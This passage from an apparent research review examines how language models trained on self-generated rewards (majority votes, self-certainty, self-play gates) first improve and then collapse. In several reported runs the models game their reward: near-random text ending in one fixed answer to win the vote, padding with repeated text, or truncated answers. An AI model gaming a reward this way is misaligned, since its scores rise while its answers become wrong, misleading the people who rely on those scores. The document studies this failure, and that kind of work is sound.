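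The paper concludes that stability depends on the data and not on the reward. But the gate runs every program, so it is an outside check. Even in the most self-reliant successful run, where the solver learned from agreement and the proposer from its own claims, an interpreter still filtered the questions used for practice. The result shows that an outside check on the questions can make up for the lack of one on the answers, but not that a model can do without both.

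In programming, this saves very little, since running a program to test whether it has a definite output also reveals that output. The finding would be more useful in a field where people could tell that a question was well posed without knowing its answer, but Pu and colleagues didn't test such a field. They also didn't test a filter like R-Zero's, which relies on the solver's own votes and so adds no outside evidence.

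They also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". Without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the interpreter than when it used the proposer's own claims. They explain that a better-informed proposer writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to agree. But in the toy language, the pairing with the better-informed proposer ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18, so giving the proposer more information doesn't always make the outcome worse.

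A gate doesn't have to be perfect, but even small leaks have effects that are easy to miss. In runs with the agreement reward and the proposer's own claims, the team let through a fixed share of the programs that had failed the check. With a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy only fell from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak, then fell to 0.004 with a 40% leak. Even with the 40% leak, the average over a broader mix of tests was slightly above its starting value, so anyone watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

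In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 when the gate was strict throughout. This is odd, because the same leak did almost no harm when present from the start. The timing may matter, or single runs may vary more than the pattern suggests.

### Running out of new tasks

Even a strict gate doesn't keep self-play improving indefinitely. In the runs by Pu and colleagues, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer contributed new problems. It then rose more slowly until about step 440, while the solver revisited stored problems, before stalling. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool. Loosening the gate didn't help, because the proposer had stopped producing enough new tasks of the right difficulty.

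Reinforcement learning makes this likely because when one type of problem earns a good reward, training makes the proposer write more of that type, and a reward for difficulty alone does not encourage other types. In Self-play SWE-RL, a plain instruction to introduce a bug led mostly to one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. This instruction gave the worst results of the three versions that Wei and colleagues compared.

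R-Zero tries to prevent repetition with BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. It groups similar problems within a batch and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward of every problem in it:

penalty = (number of problems in the group) / (number of problems in the batch)

If 32 of 128 problems are near-copies, each loses 0.25. This crude penalty helps. Without it, Qwen3-4B-Base's maths average fell from 49.1 to 45.8.

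But BLEU compares wording, so it can miss that two problems teach the solver the same method. "A train covers 180 km in three hours; how far does it go in five?" and "Six identical notebooks cost £12; what would ten cost?" share few word sequences, yet both need the same two steps. If a proposer wrote 128 versions of this problem in different enough words, each would form its own group, and the penalty would be less than 0.01. BLEU can also make problems that need different methods look alike. Changing "with replacement" to "without replacement" in a probability problem leaves most of the wording intact but calls for a different calculation. And because R-Zero compares problems only within a batch, the proposer can return to the same ideas in every round.

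Other systems try to change what the proposer writes instead of penalising repetition afterwards. Absolute Zero shows the proposer earlier tasks and asks for something different. When Zhao, Wu and colleagues stopped showing it those tasks, the overall score fell from 46.8 to 43.8, a larger drop than from leaving the proposer untrained. The request relies on the model's own sense of what counts as different, which may cover more than wording, but no one checks it. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) uses a diagnosis of the model to guide task choice, though it keeps R-Zero's BLEU penalty. Pu and colleagues also point to Self-Guided Self-Play, a 2026 method in which a third role scores problems for relevance.

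Outside material is another remedy. Wei and colleagues got their best results when the proposer sometimes removed large pieces of code and sometimes reversed real changes from a project's history, since the reversals supplied bugs it hadn't invented. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks to the pool. SPICE effectively does this at every step, since each question starts from a different passage. Its three-point gain from documents may therefore come from more varied questions, more reliable answers, or both, and the comparison with and without documents can't separate these effects.

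## Why these rewards work at first

A model that trains on its own confidence or on majority votes among its answers gets no outside information about which answers are correct, yet its accuracy often rises early in training. The usual explanation is sharpening, in which training moves probability towards outputs the model already scores highly. This raises accuracy when those outputs are correct more often than the model's average output.

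### Knowledge that is hard to reach

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) ask how a model can improve by learning only from its own outputs. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that processing can't create information that wasn't in the input, so such a model can't acquire facts it lacked. They suggest that models contain "hidden knowledge", which is present in the weights but rarely appears in ordinary sampling. On this view, self-training makes existing information easier to use.

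Such knowledge can stay hidden because a model writes one token at a time. It can easily calculate the probability of a finished response by multiplying the token probabilities, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, can miss it. Suppose a model begins with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it chooses equally among five continuations, so each of those responses has a probability of 12%. After B, it chooses one continuation 90% of the time, so that response has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding begins with A and produces a response a third as likely as the best one.

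Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards the responses with the highest self-reward, a score that comes from the model itself. Their main example is the log-probability of the whole response under the original model. With a drift penalty of strength β, the best attainable policy is then

p_new(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, this squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. In the example, the best response rises from 36% to 64%. Greedy decoding now returns it, as it always does when one response has more than half the probability.

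Huang and colleagues tested whether a model's more probable responses are also better. Using seven models and six tasks, they sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the most probable one. This often beat greedy decoding, and fine-tuning some of the models on the selected responses also improved them. For one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, correct solutions to MATH problems had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones, but this is weaker evidence because the comparison pools easy and hard problems.

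They also prove a limit on methods that can only sample responses and read off their probabilities. In the worst case, the number of samples such a method needs grows with the coverage coefficient, the average over questions of

1 / (probability of the most likely response)

If the model's most likely response has a probability of 1%, a batch of 64 samples has a 47% chance of including it. At 0.1%, the chance is 6%. The requirement to find this response is less strict if training only needs one close to it, and in theory deliberate exploration can relax the requirement further.

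Hidden knowledge may also show up in the intermediate steps of a solution. While developing CoVo, Zhang and colleagues found that the model usually settled on the final answer early in correct solutions and wavered longer in incorrect ones. CoVo averages its score over the solutions that share an answer, so a rare answer can earn more than the most common one. It also gives a bonus for less probable tokens, which works against sharpening.

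### How the majority answer grows

A majority vote sharpens the distribution over final answers. He and colleagues derive the effect from the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, which multiplies the probability of an output with reward r by e^(r/β) and then rescales. The multiplier is e^(1/β) for solutions with the majority answer and 1 for all others. If p is the total probability of all solutions that end in the majority answer, then

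p_new = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Dividing by 1 − p_new gives a simpler rule for the odds:

p_new / (1 − p_new) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

A full step trains the policy to the optimum for the current vote. If the reference model is the policy at the start of the step, each full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β).

With β = 1 the multiplier is about 2.72. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct answer 35% of the time, and other answers 25% of the time.

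| Answer | Start | After one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority answer | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Correct rival | 35% | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| All others | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% |

If the correct answer had started at 40%, the same calculation would have given a final accuracy of 93% on this question. The early gains therefore come from questions where the correct answer is already the most common one but the model doesn't give it every time.

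The update also raises the probability of every solution that reaches the majority answer by the same factor, so lucky guesses remain as common relative to sound derivations as they were before.

He et al. extend the argument to confidence rewards. They express most intrinsic rewards in terms of the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch, between the model's distribution and a chosen comparison distribution. They argue that all these rewards sharpen the model, although some may favour particular tokens and others whole solutions or final answers.

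### What the theorem assumes

According to one theorem, repeated updates with a majority-vote reward make the majority answer's probability, p, converge to 1. The gap, 1 − p, shrinks geometrically, by a factor of e^(−1/β) with each update.

This holds only if the majority answer never changes. He et al. tested this assumption by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer stayed the same for all 50 steps. Its probability was between 7% and 15% at the start, depending on the problem, and between 98.5% and 99.8% at the end.

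Their ordinary training runs use only eight samples per vote. In the example above, the correct answer would get more votes than the wrong one in about 36% of eight-sample votes and tie with it in another 16%. Even with 1,024 samples, it would win about 3% of the time. A few such wins early in training could give the correct answer a lasting lead. When training covers many questions, updates from other questions can also change the majority answer to a given question.

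The repeated gains in the table also require replacing the reference model with the latest policy at each step, as the derivation does. GRPO usually keeps the original model as its reference throughout training. If neither the reference nor the vote changes, the optimum doesn't change either, so the wrong answer in the example stops at 64% however long training continues. This ceiling matters less when the drift penalty is weak. With β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the multiplier is e²⁵, or about 72 billion, so the majority answer can take nearly all the probability even with a fixed reference.

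Real updates also cover only part of the distance to the optimum. The theorem's main statement assumes that the majority answer's probability rises at every step, but that is not enough for it to reach 1. A probability could rise from 40% to 50%, 55% and 57.5%, with each gain half the size of the last, and never pass 60%. The proof in the appendix therefore uses a stronger assumption, that every update covers at least a fixed fraction η_min of the distance to the full-step optimum. Writing α for e^(1/β), an update that covers a fraction η leaves an error of

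1 − p_new = (1 − p) · [1 − η · (α − 1)p / (1 + (α − 1)p)]

Since p never falls below its starting value p₀, each update removes at least a fraction η_min · (α − 1)p₀ / (1 + (α − 1)p₀) of the remaining error, so p converges to 1. The published proof replaces the second factor with (α − 1)/α, its value at p = 1. This overstates the progress of every earlier update, but the bound with p₀ still proves convergence.

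In the example, updates that cover a tenth of the distance would each remove at least 4% of the error. The rate of e^(−1/β) applies only to full steps near the limit. With β = 1, each of those steps removes 63% of the error, while the first full step in the example removes 41%.

GRPO doesn't guarantee this minimum progress. When the majority answer has a probability of 99%, all eight samples agree 92% of the time, and when they agree, the question produces no update. The four-problem experiment suggests that progress can still be steady enough in practice.

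The theorem applies only to the questions used in training. In another test, He and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 1,024 questions, then trained the model for 1,024 updates on the votes from these original samples. The model came to match the votes completely, but its accuracy on three other maths benchmarks fell to zero. To explain results like this, we need to know how training on one question affects others.

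### Training on one problem at a time

To separate these effects, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random MATH-500 problems. The reward was confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens in a solution. Each run used eight solutions per update and made 100 passes over its problem. They tracked whether greedy decoding gave the correct answer and whether the highest-reward sample was correct.

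Of the 25 problems, only two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had started with. In the two problems that improved, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct even while greedy decoding was wrong. This fits the account by Huang and colleagues, in which a model can assign a high score to a response that greedy decoding misses. In the problem that got worse, the highest-reward sample alternated between correct and incorrect.

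A second experiment used six problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. He et al. again trained on each problem separately, then tested the model on two problems it hadn't trained on. Its greedy-decoded answers went from wrong to right on both, although training had mostly reinforced wrong answers.

Both test problems had improved in the first experiment, so the model's confidence was already known to favour correct solutions to them. The result shows that sharpening on one problem can carry over to another, but two favourable cases can't show how often this helps. The problem that had gone from right to wrong would have been a useful third test.

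They found a similar effect with majority votes. They trained the model on 32 problems for which its most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of 64 samples. At most two of the majority votes were correct early in training, and none were after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. This gain doesn't prove that the wrong labels taught useful reasoning, since even random rewards can improve some Qwen models.

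### Why updates from wrong votes can help

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (October 2026) offered a more general explanation for the effect across questions. Training adds up the updates from a batch of questions and applies the total to one set of weights. They estimate that in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. They also examined 76 questions with a wrong majority answer in the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, and estimate that the combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

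This helps reconcile their findings with the single-problem experiments. When a batch contains one question, that question's vote or confidence score determines the whole update. In a large batch, the other questions can outweigh a wrong label.

Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority votes with the update that true rewards would give on the same solutions:

G_vote = (1 − s) · G_true + E

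Here s measures shrinkage, the part of the true update that is missing from the vote-based update, and E is misdirection, the part of the vote-based update that is perpendicular to the true one. Shrinkage makes the step smaller without changing its direction. Misdirection comes from questions whose majority answer is wrong, and its size depends on whether the errors from those questions point in the same direction.

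Errors in unrelated directions partly cancel. If the average cosine between pairs of updates is ρ, then B updates of length 1 have a combined length of

√(B · (1 + (B − 1)ρ))

The combined length of B updates is √B when ρ = 0, but with a positive ρ it eventually grows in proportion to B. For true rewards on Qwen3-4B-Base, ρ was about 0.022 on questions with a correct majority. At that value, 256 updates have a combined length of about 41. If 30% of the votes are wrong, and each error is as long as a true update but unrelated to the other errors, the errors have a combined length of about 9, so misdirection is 21% of the true update. In a batch of 16 questions, it would be 47%. If the errors shared a direction as strongly as the true updates do, misdirection would never fall below 30%, however large the batch.

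For random mistakes, the calculation is even simpler. If each right-or-wrong reward r has a probability ε of being flipped, its expected value is

(1 − 2ε) · r + ε

If each 0-or-1 reward is flipped with probability ε, subtracting the group mean removes the constant ε from the expected reward. The expected update keeps its direction and is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, as long as ε is below one half and training doesn't also divide by the group's standard deviation. With 30% of the rewards flipped, 40% of the expected update remains.

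### Testing the explanation

Wilson and colleagues measured these updates in five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They corrected for the noise from using a limited set of questions, then estimated the cosine between the expected updates from votes and from true rewards. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction. The estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013, with sampling error accounting for values above 1. The Llama results were less certain, with intervals from about 0.92 to 1.07.

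They also compared different kinds of error on the same solutions from Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Reward | Solutions scored incorrectly | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True rewards, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True rewards, about 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True rewards, about 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Self-certainty, as in Intuitor | Not applicable | 0.902 |
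| Length of the solution | Not applicable | −0.415 |

The length rule flips the rewards of the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones. It causes as many errors as random flipping, but its errors all favour shorter solutions, so they don't cancel out.

Confidence rewards have a similar weakness, because they favour confident solutions on every question. After controlling for length, the update from self-certainty had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97 with the true update on the Qwen models, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models. The explanation therefore fits the early success of voting rewards better than that of confidence rewards.

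The main comparison leaves out questions whose solutions were all right or all wrong, since true rewards produce no update there. But when every solution is wrong, a vote can still push the model towards one of the wrong answers. Including the omitted questions for Qwen3-4B-Base barely changed the expected direction, with a cosine of 0.985, but it raised the misdirection in that batch from 43% to 75% of the true update. A single update can therefore contain a large error even when the average direction is good.

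To see what happens over a longer period, Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with votes and once with true rewards, using the same 256 questions at each step. They tested it on 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority answer had become correct on 13 of the 66 problems where it was originally wrong, and wrong on three of the 68 where it was originally right. The 20% correction rate was nearly three times what they would expect from resampling alone.

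On all of MATH-500, the two rewards improved single solutions by similar amounts but differed in how much they improved the vote:

| Measure | Gain with votes | Gain with true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single solution | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Accuracy of a vote over 64 solutions | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

Training on votes mostly made the model's preferred answers more reliable, as sharpening theory predicts. It also corrected some of those preferences, though training on true rewards corrected more.

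Models that receive similar updates at each step can still end up different. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues examined, errors in the updates accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Doubling the batch size didn't close the gap in vote accuracy. The votes also had to come from the current model. At step 20, the original model's majority answers were correct on 33% of questions, compared with 35% for the current model's, but they delivered only 63% of the true update, compared with 98%.

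The explanation thus requires large batches of varied questions, fresh votes and errors that don't follow a common pattern. Widely shared misconceptions would give the errors a common pattern, and reusing the same questions could let small errors build up. The evidence from training is still limited to short runs on one Qwen model.

### What "no new knowledge" means

He and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards amplify a model's existing preferences and don't discover new knowledge. This is correct if "knowledge" means information about the answers, because the trained weights depend on the original weights, the questions and random sampling, and nobody supplies correct answers or checks the model's answers. The questions can add some information, since their wording may contain facts and their selection determines which skills the model practises.

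A model can still become reliable at something it used to do only occasionally. Suppose it gives the correct answer 10% of the time and each of 90 wrong answers 1% of the time. With β = 1 and a new reference model at each step, four full steps raise the probability of the correct answer to 23%, 45%, 69% and then 86%. A single attempt will then usually be correct. Training on other questions can have a similar effect when it strengthens a method that the model rarely used.

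But if the other 90% had all gone to one wrong answer, the same four steps would have reduced the correct answer to 0.2%. With an outside check, training could reinforce the correct answer in both cases, as long as it appeared among the samples.

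## When and how training on these rewards collapses

When researchers keep training on an intrinsic reward, accuracy usually rises, levels off and then falls. The fall can be slow, or it can be a collapse, in which the reward stays high or rises while true accuracy drops steeply. Collapsed models often end up below their accuracy before this training, and far below the level implied by the theorem about majority votes. Under that theorem, the model settles on its initial majority answer to each question, so accuracy should level off at the share of questions where that answer was right and stay there.

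### From parity to a single answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (May 2025) continued majority-vote training after performance had peaked. Their method, self-rewarded training (SRT), uses the same reward as TTRL, but they trained mainly on large problem sets and tested the model on other questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets: 12,000 MATH problems, 919 older AIME problems, and DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 competition problems. Each update used 16 problems with 32 solutions to each. In parallel runs, they based the reward on the true answers instead.

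On MATH and AIME, SRT's best accuracy roughly matched that of training on true answers. On DAPO, the two runs improved together at first, but SRT peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then declined, while the run with true answers kept improving. SRT's peak accuracy was about 75% of the other run's final accuracy. At 16 problems per update, the SRT model had seen at most 9,600 problems when its accuracy peaked. This was less than one pass through the set, so repeated practice on the same problems can't explain the decline.

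As accuracy fell, the reward jumped, and so did the KL divergence from the original model. In the outputs, Shafayat and colleagues found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Attempts that agree on one answer earn the full reward, and the vote counts only final answers. If the correct result were 36 but most of the model's attempts ended in 0, an attempt that worked out 36 and then answered 0 would receive full reward, while one that answered 36 would get nothing.

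Such a state is also hard to leave, because a unanimous vote produces no update. Only the drift penalty pulls the model back, and SRT gave that penalty a weight of just 0.001.

Shafayat and colleagues recommend early stopping, keeping the version of the model that scores best on a small set of questions with known answers. This preserves the model's best performance, but it misses the later gains that training on true answers brought, and it again requires some human labels. In these runs, easier problems also seemed to delay collapse, though they didn't prevent it. On MATH, collapse came only after more than two passes through the data, or over 1,500 updates. The votes are probably right more often on easier problems, although the two sets of problems may differ in other ways too.

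### Twenty useful updates

Confidence rewards can start to lower accuracy much sooner. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*No Free Lunch*, June 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 MATH problems, using self-certainty, token entropy or the average log-probability of the output as the reward. With 128 problems per update, accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes to below the untrained model's. Intuitor's original run on Qwen2.5-3B had a milder version of this pattern. Qwen2.5-Math, however, kept improving throughout training.

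Most of the early gain came from the models following answer-format instructions. Their reasoning improved only slightly, then got worse after about 20 updates.

The team also counted linking words such as "but", "wait", "since" and "because", which became rarer during training. These words tend to appear where the model is uncertain what to write next. For example, it could write "wait" and check a step, or it could carry on, so its probability is spread over several tokens. A reward for low entropy discourages such points. This may help at first, if the model wanders or doubts correct work, but do harm later, when the model stops reconsidering mistakes. The word counts fit this explanation but don't establish that the missing words caused the decline.

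Instruction-tuned models gained little, and some got worse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' lower initial entropy, which leaves less to sharpen. To test this, they blended the weights of a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions and trained the blends on self-certainty.

He et al. dispute that entropy predicts which models will do well. In their majority-vote runs, the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B started with higher entropy than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a related model fine-tuned on worked reasoning. Yet by step 200 the share of correct rewards had fallen almost to zero in the pretrained model, while it stayed above 80% in the fine-tuned one. The two findings may concern different things, since high entropy can leave room for a quick early gain without delaying collapse.

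### How the same reward can help and then harm

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a confidence reward can produce both phases. A model gives one of three responses to a question. At the start, 80% of its responses are hesitant and wrong, 19% are fairly confident and correct, and 1% are very confident and wrong. Each unit of training multiplies the weight of the correct response by e (about 2.7) and the weight of the very confident wrong response by e² (about 7.4). The weights are then rescaled to sum to one.

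| Training | Hesitant error | Correct | Confident error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 unit | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| 2 units | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| 3 units | 9% | 44% | 47% |
| 4 units | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| 5 units | 0.3% | 11% | 88% |

Accuracy peaks at just under 52% and then falls towards zero, while the model's average confidence keeps rising. At first, training mostly replaces hesitant errors with correct answers, because confident errors are too rare to matter. Later it replaces correct answers with confident errors. Any other output that scores higher than a correct solution, such as repetitive text, can displace correct answers in the same way. Testing the model before training would give little warning, since such outputs make up only 1% of its responses.

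Lu and colleagues built this case to show that the pattern is possible, and real models are far more complicated. The case also doesn't directly describe majority voting, where an answer's reward depends on how common it is. A rare error therefore earns nothing until other changes in the model make it common.

### Longer runs and better settings

Poor training settings could also cause a decline. He and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO's roughly 17,000 problems, using 64 problems per step and eight solutions to each. They varied four settings, one at a time, for each of five rewards. With majority voting, the results were:

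| Setting | Effect on majority-vote training |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | At 0.6 and 0.8 the labels became unstable. At 1.2 training stayed stable for longer than at 1.0 but reached a lower peak. |
| Solutions per problem | With 32, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for a full pass of about 270 steps. |
| Mini-batch size | Updating on one problem at a time led to collapse within 20 steps. Updating once on all 64 was the most stable. |
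| Drift penalty | A penalty of β = 0.005 delayed collapse by about 40 steps and made training more erratic. |

The mini-batch result looks dramatic partly because each step contains many updates. When the model trains on one problem at a time, its weights change 64 times per step, so 20 steps contain up to 1,280 updates. The later updates in a step also rely on solutions and votes from an outdated version of the model.

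Sampling more solutions per problem did harm, even though it makes the vote more reliable. He and colleagues suggest that the extra solutions also strengthen the push towards the majority answer. Wang and colleagues had found that more votes made TTRL steadier on the small AMC test, but extra votes correct only random mistakes in the labels, not wrong majorities.

The team then combined the most stable settings and kept training. The model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data. The team concludes that collapse is inevitable and that better engineering only postpones it.

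Their own results are less uniform than that. Training on self-certainty stayed stable however many solutions they sampled, although it brought little improvement, and adding a drift penalty prevented its collapse in their runs. The fine-tuned DeepSeek model also stayed stable. These runs may have been too short to show collapse, but in that case they can't establish that it was coming. The 1,000-step run is strong evidence that tuning these four settings doesn't prevent collapse in one small model, but whether every model and every intrinsic reward must fail remains open.

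### Short answers, repetition and slow decline

The five rewards failed in different ways on the same model and data. Training on raw sequence probability, the reward used in RLSC, made answers too short because each extra token lowers the score. If each token has a probability of 0.98, a 50-token answer scores 0.36 and a 200-token solution scores 0.018. A brief guess therefore scores about 20 times as high as a worked solution, even when the model is equally confident in each token.

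He et al. suggest averaging over the tokens to remove this bias. But averaging lets a model improve its reward by adding repetitive text. Suppose a 200-token solution has an average entropy of 0.40 nats per token, and the model adds 600 tokens of repetition at 0.01 nats each. The average falls to 0.11, so the reward improves although the reasoning is the same. In their runs, rewarding low average token entropy or high average log-probability led models to pad their answers with repeated text.

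However, the formula alone doesn't determine the outcome. In *No Free Lunch*, which also used averaged rewards, some runs ended with a sudden, sharp drop in answer length. An average favours predictable text of any length, and a very short reply can be as predictable as a very repetitive one.

Self-certainty and majority voting declined more gradually and didn't collapse within one pass. Majority voting scores only the final answer, so it doesn't directly reward short or repetitive wording. He et al. describe self-certainty as a less aggressive form of sharpening than maximising probability directly.

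But self-certainty can also fail quickly. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, the model's accuracy on MATH reached 73.4% at step 30 and fell to zero by step 80, while its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5. Their peak learning rate was three times that used by He and colleagues, which may explain much of the difference. Zhao and colleagues had warned that Intuitor was sensitive to the learning rate.

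A wrong solution can receive a higher self-certainty score than a correct one. When asked for the sum of the proper divisors of the sum of the proper divisors of 284, an early version of the Intuitor-trained model answered correctly, with a self-certainty of 93.7. The final version calculated that 284 divided by two is 142 but left 142 out of its list of divisors. It then checked the incomplete list repeatedly, which made the text longer and the model more confident without correcting the error. Its wrong solution had a self-certainty of 101.6.

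### Why small training sets stayed stable

He et al. trained the same model with majority-vote rewards on random subsets of DAPO, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Each run took 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but runs with 512 or more developed the familiar gap between reward and accuracy. In three repetitions with different random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

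The model with the smallest set trained on each problem 600 times, while the model with the largest saw most problems only once. The team suggests that a small set causes local overfitting, where the model becomes certain of particular answers without changing how it reasons in general. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the training problems, was only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

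Small sets may also be stable partly for a simpler reason, which is that their training signal runs out. With 32 problems, the model's answers soon agreed on nearly all of them, so the votes produced few further updates. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the answers differ, and training on each one can change weights that the other problems share. Running out of signal would also limit how much a model can learn from a small set.

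This is relevant to test-time training, where a model adapts to the questions it has to answer. In another training run, on the 40 questions of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. He et al. therefore recommend training on small test sets as a safe use of intrinsic rewards.

Training on a small test set isn't always safe. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, one small model's accuracy fell to zero on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. A small set may protect the model's general abilities, but the model's sampled answers can still agree on wrong answers to the questions in the set. The boundary between 128 and 512 problems doesn't always hold either, since TTRL improved several models on the 500 questions of MATH-500. Adapting to a small test set makes most sense when there is already reason to think the model's most common answers are usually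 right.

### Predicting which models will learn

Models that resist collapse longer may also learn better from true rewards. Fully training every candidate model to compare them takes a lot of compute, so He and colleagues propose a shorter test, Model Collapse Step. They train each model on majority votes and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of attempts that receive the same reward from the vote as from the true answer.

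Reward accuracy can stay far above this 1% threshold even when the majority answer is wrong. Suppose three of eight attempts share a wrong answer and the other five give different wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards the three but correctly gives the other five nothing, so reward accuracy is 62.5%. It reaches zero only when the majority answer is wrong and no attempt gives a different wrong answer. A value below 1% therefore means that almost all the majority answers are wrong, as happens when a collapsed model gives the same wrong answer every time.

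The team compared seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Models that collapsed later generally gained more on AIME 2024 from one pass of training on true answers. The collapse step predicted these gains at least as well as a common alternative, the difference between a model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts and its chance in a single attempt. To save time, the team also used settings that speed up collapse. The models then collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and their ranking stayed fairly stable. The team estimated that testing all seven this way took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training on true answers.

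He et al. say the test needs no true answers, but they define reward accuracy by comparing every reward with the true one. Without those answers, a researcher could watch for unanimous votes, but a model that consistently answered correctly would produce them too. Seven models are also a small sample, and the ranking may mislead when comparing models of different sizes, because in their other runs the larger of two related models sometimes collapsed first.

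Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, find that rapid saturation of the training reward is a related warning sign. A model saturates at the first step where its average reward reaches 99% of its highest value. They trained two models on eight maths problems with true answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to saturate and had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 by then. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and had gained 10.8 points. They found that models which saturate quickly often reach correct answers through reasoning that doesn't support them, a sign that they are memorising.

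The training reward doesn't show this. When the team corrupted the labels of at least half the problems, the Llama model did worse on the tests, yet its training reward rose at nearly the same rate as with clean labels. Rahman and colleagues report the same split between model families with self-generated rewards. Qwen models improved on held-out maths and science questions, but Llama models did not.

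Earlier training could change this. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on explicit reasoning enabled it to learn from few examples, noisy labels and self-generated rewards, but fine-tuning it on final solutions alone did not. Further pretraining on maths strengthened the effect. In the runs by He and colleagues, a pretrained Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a version fine-tuned on examples improved at first and collapsed later.

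### Rephrased questions and a slower teacher

Some researchers have instead changed the reward to make it harder to exploit. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers two methods and a combination of both. In the first, the model answers a question and a rephrased version of it, and the majority answer to each serves as the pseudo-label for the other. An error caused by one wording then earns less reward, because the other wording may not trigger it.

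The second method takes its pseudo-labels from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes more slowly. After each step, the teacher's weights become a weighted average:

new teacher = α · old teacher + (1 − α) · current model

If α were fixed at 0.99, for instance, the teacher would take 69 steps to reflect half of a lasting change in the model. The method instead raises α during training, so the teacher follows the model quickly at first and hardly at all by the end.

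Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They report that training with their method stayed stable, while training with simpler self-generated rewards often collapsed. When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on MATH, the three versions of their method scored between 80.8% and 81.4% on MATH-500, compared with 79.8% for rewards from ordinary majority voting and 82.6% for rewards from true answers. On AIME 2024, all three versions scored slightly below ordinary majority voting.

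Rephrasing the question doesn't protect against a model that answers 0 to everything, because the model would answer 0 to both versions and receive the full reward. A slowly updated teacher protects better. If the model suddenly starts answering 0, the teacher still gives varied answers, so the model loses reward at once. Gradual drift is harder to stop because the teacher eventually follows it. Updating the teacher more slowly reduces this risk, but its labels then also improve more slowly. The reported runs show that Co-rewarding can outlast simpler methods, but gradual drift could still cause collapse in a longer run.

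### Selective feedback

Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2026, compares solutions by their self-certainty in several groups of tokens instead of by their overall average. It sorts each solution's tokens from most to least certain and takes ten groups of 100 tokens, spaced evenly from the top of the ranking to the bottom. One solution beats another if its average certainty is higher in at least eight of the ten groups. A solution receives a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise. SIF ignores solutions shorter than 550 tokens and skips problems whose solutions all receive the same reward.

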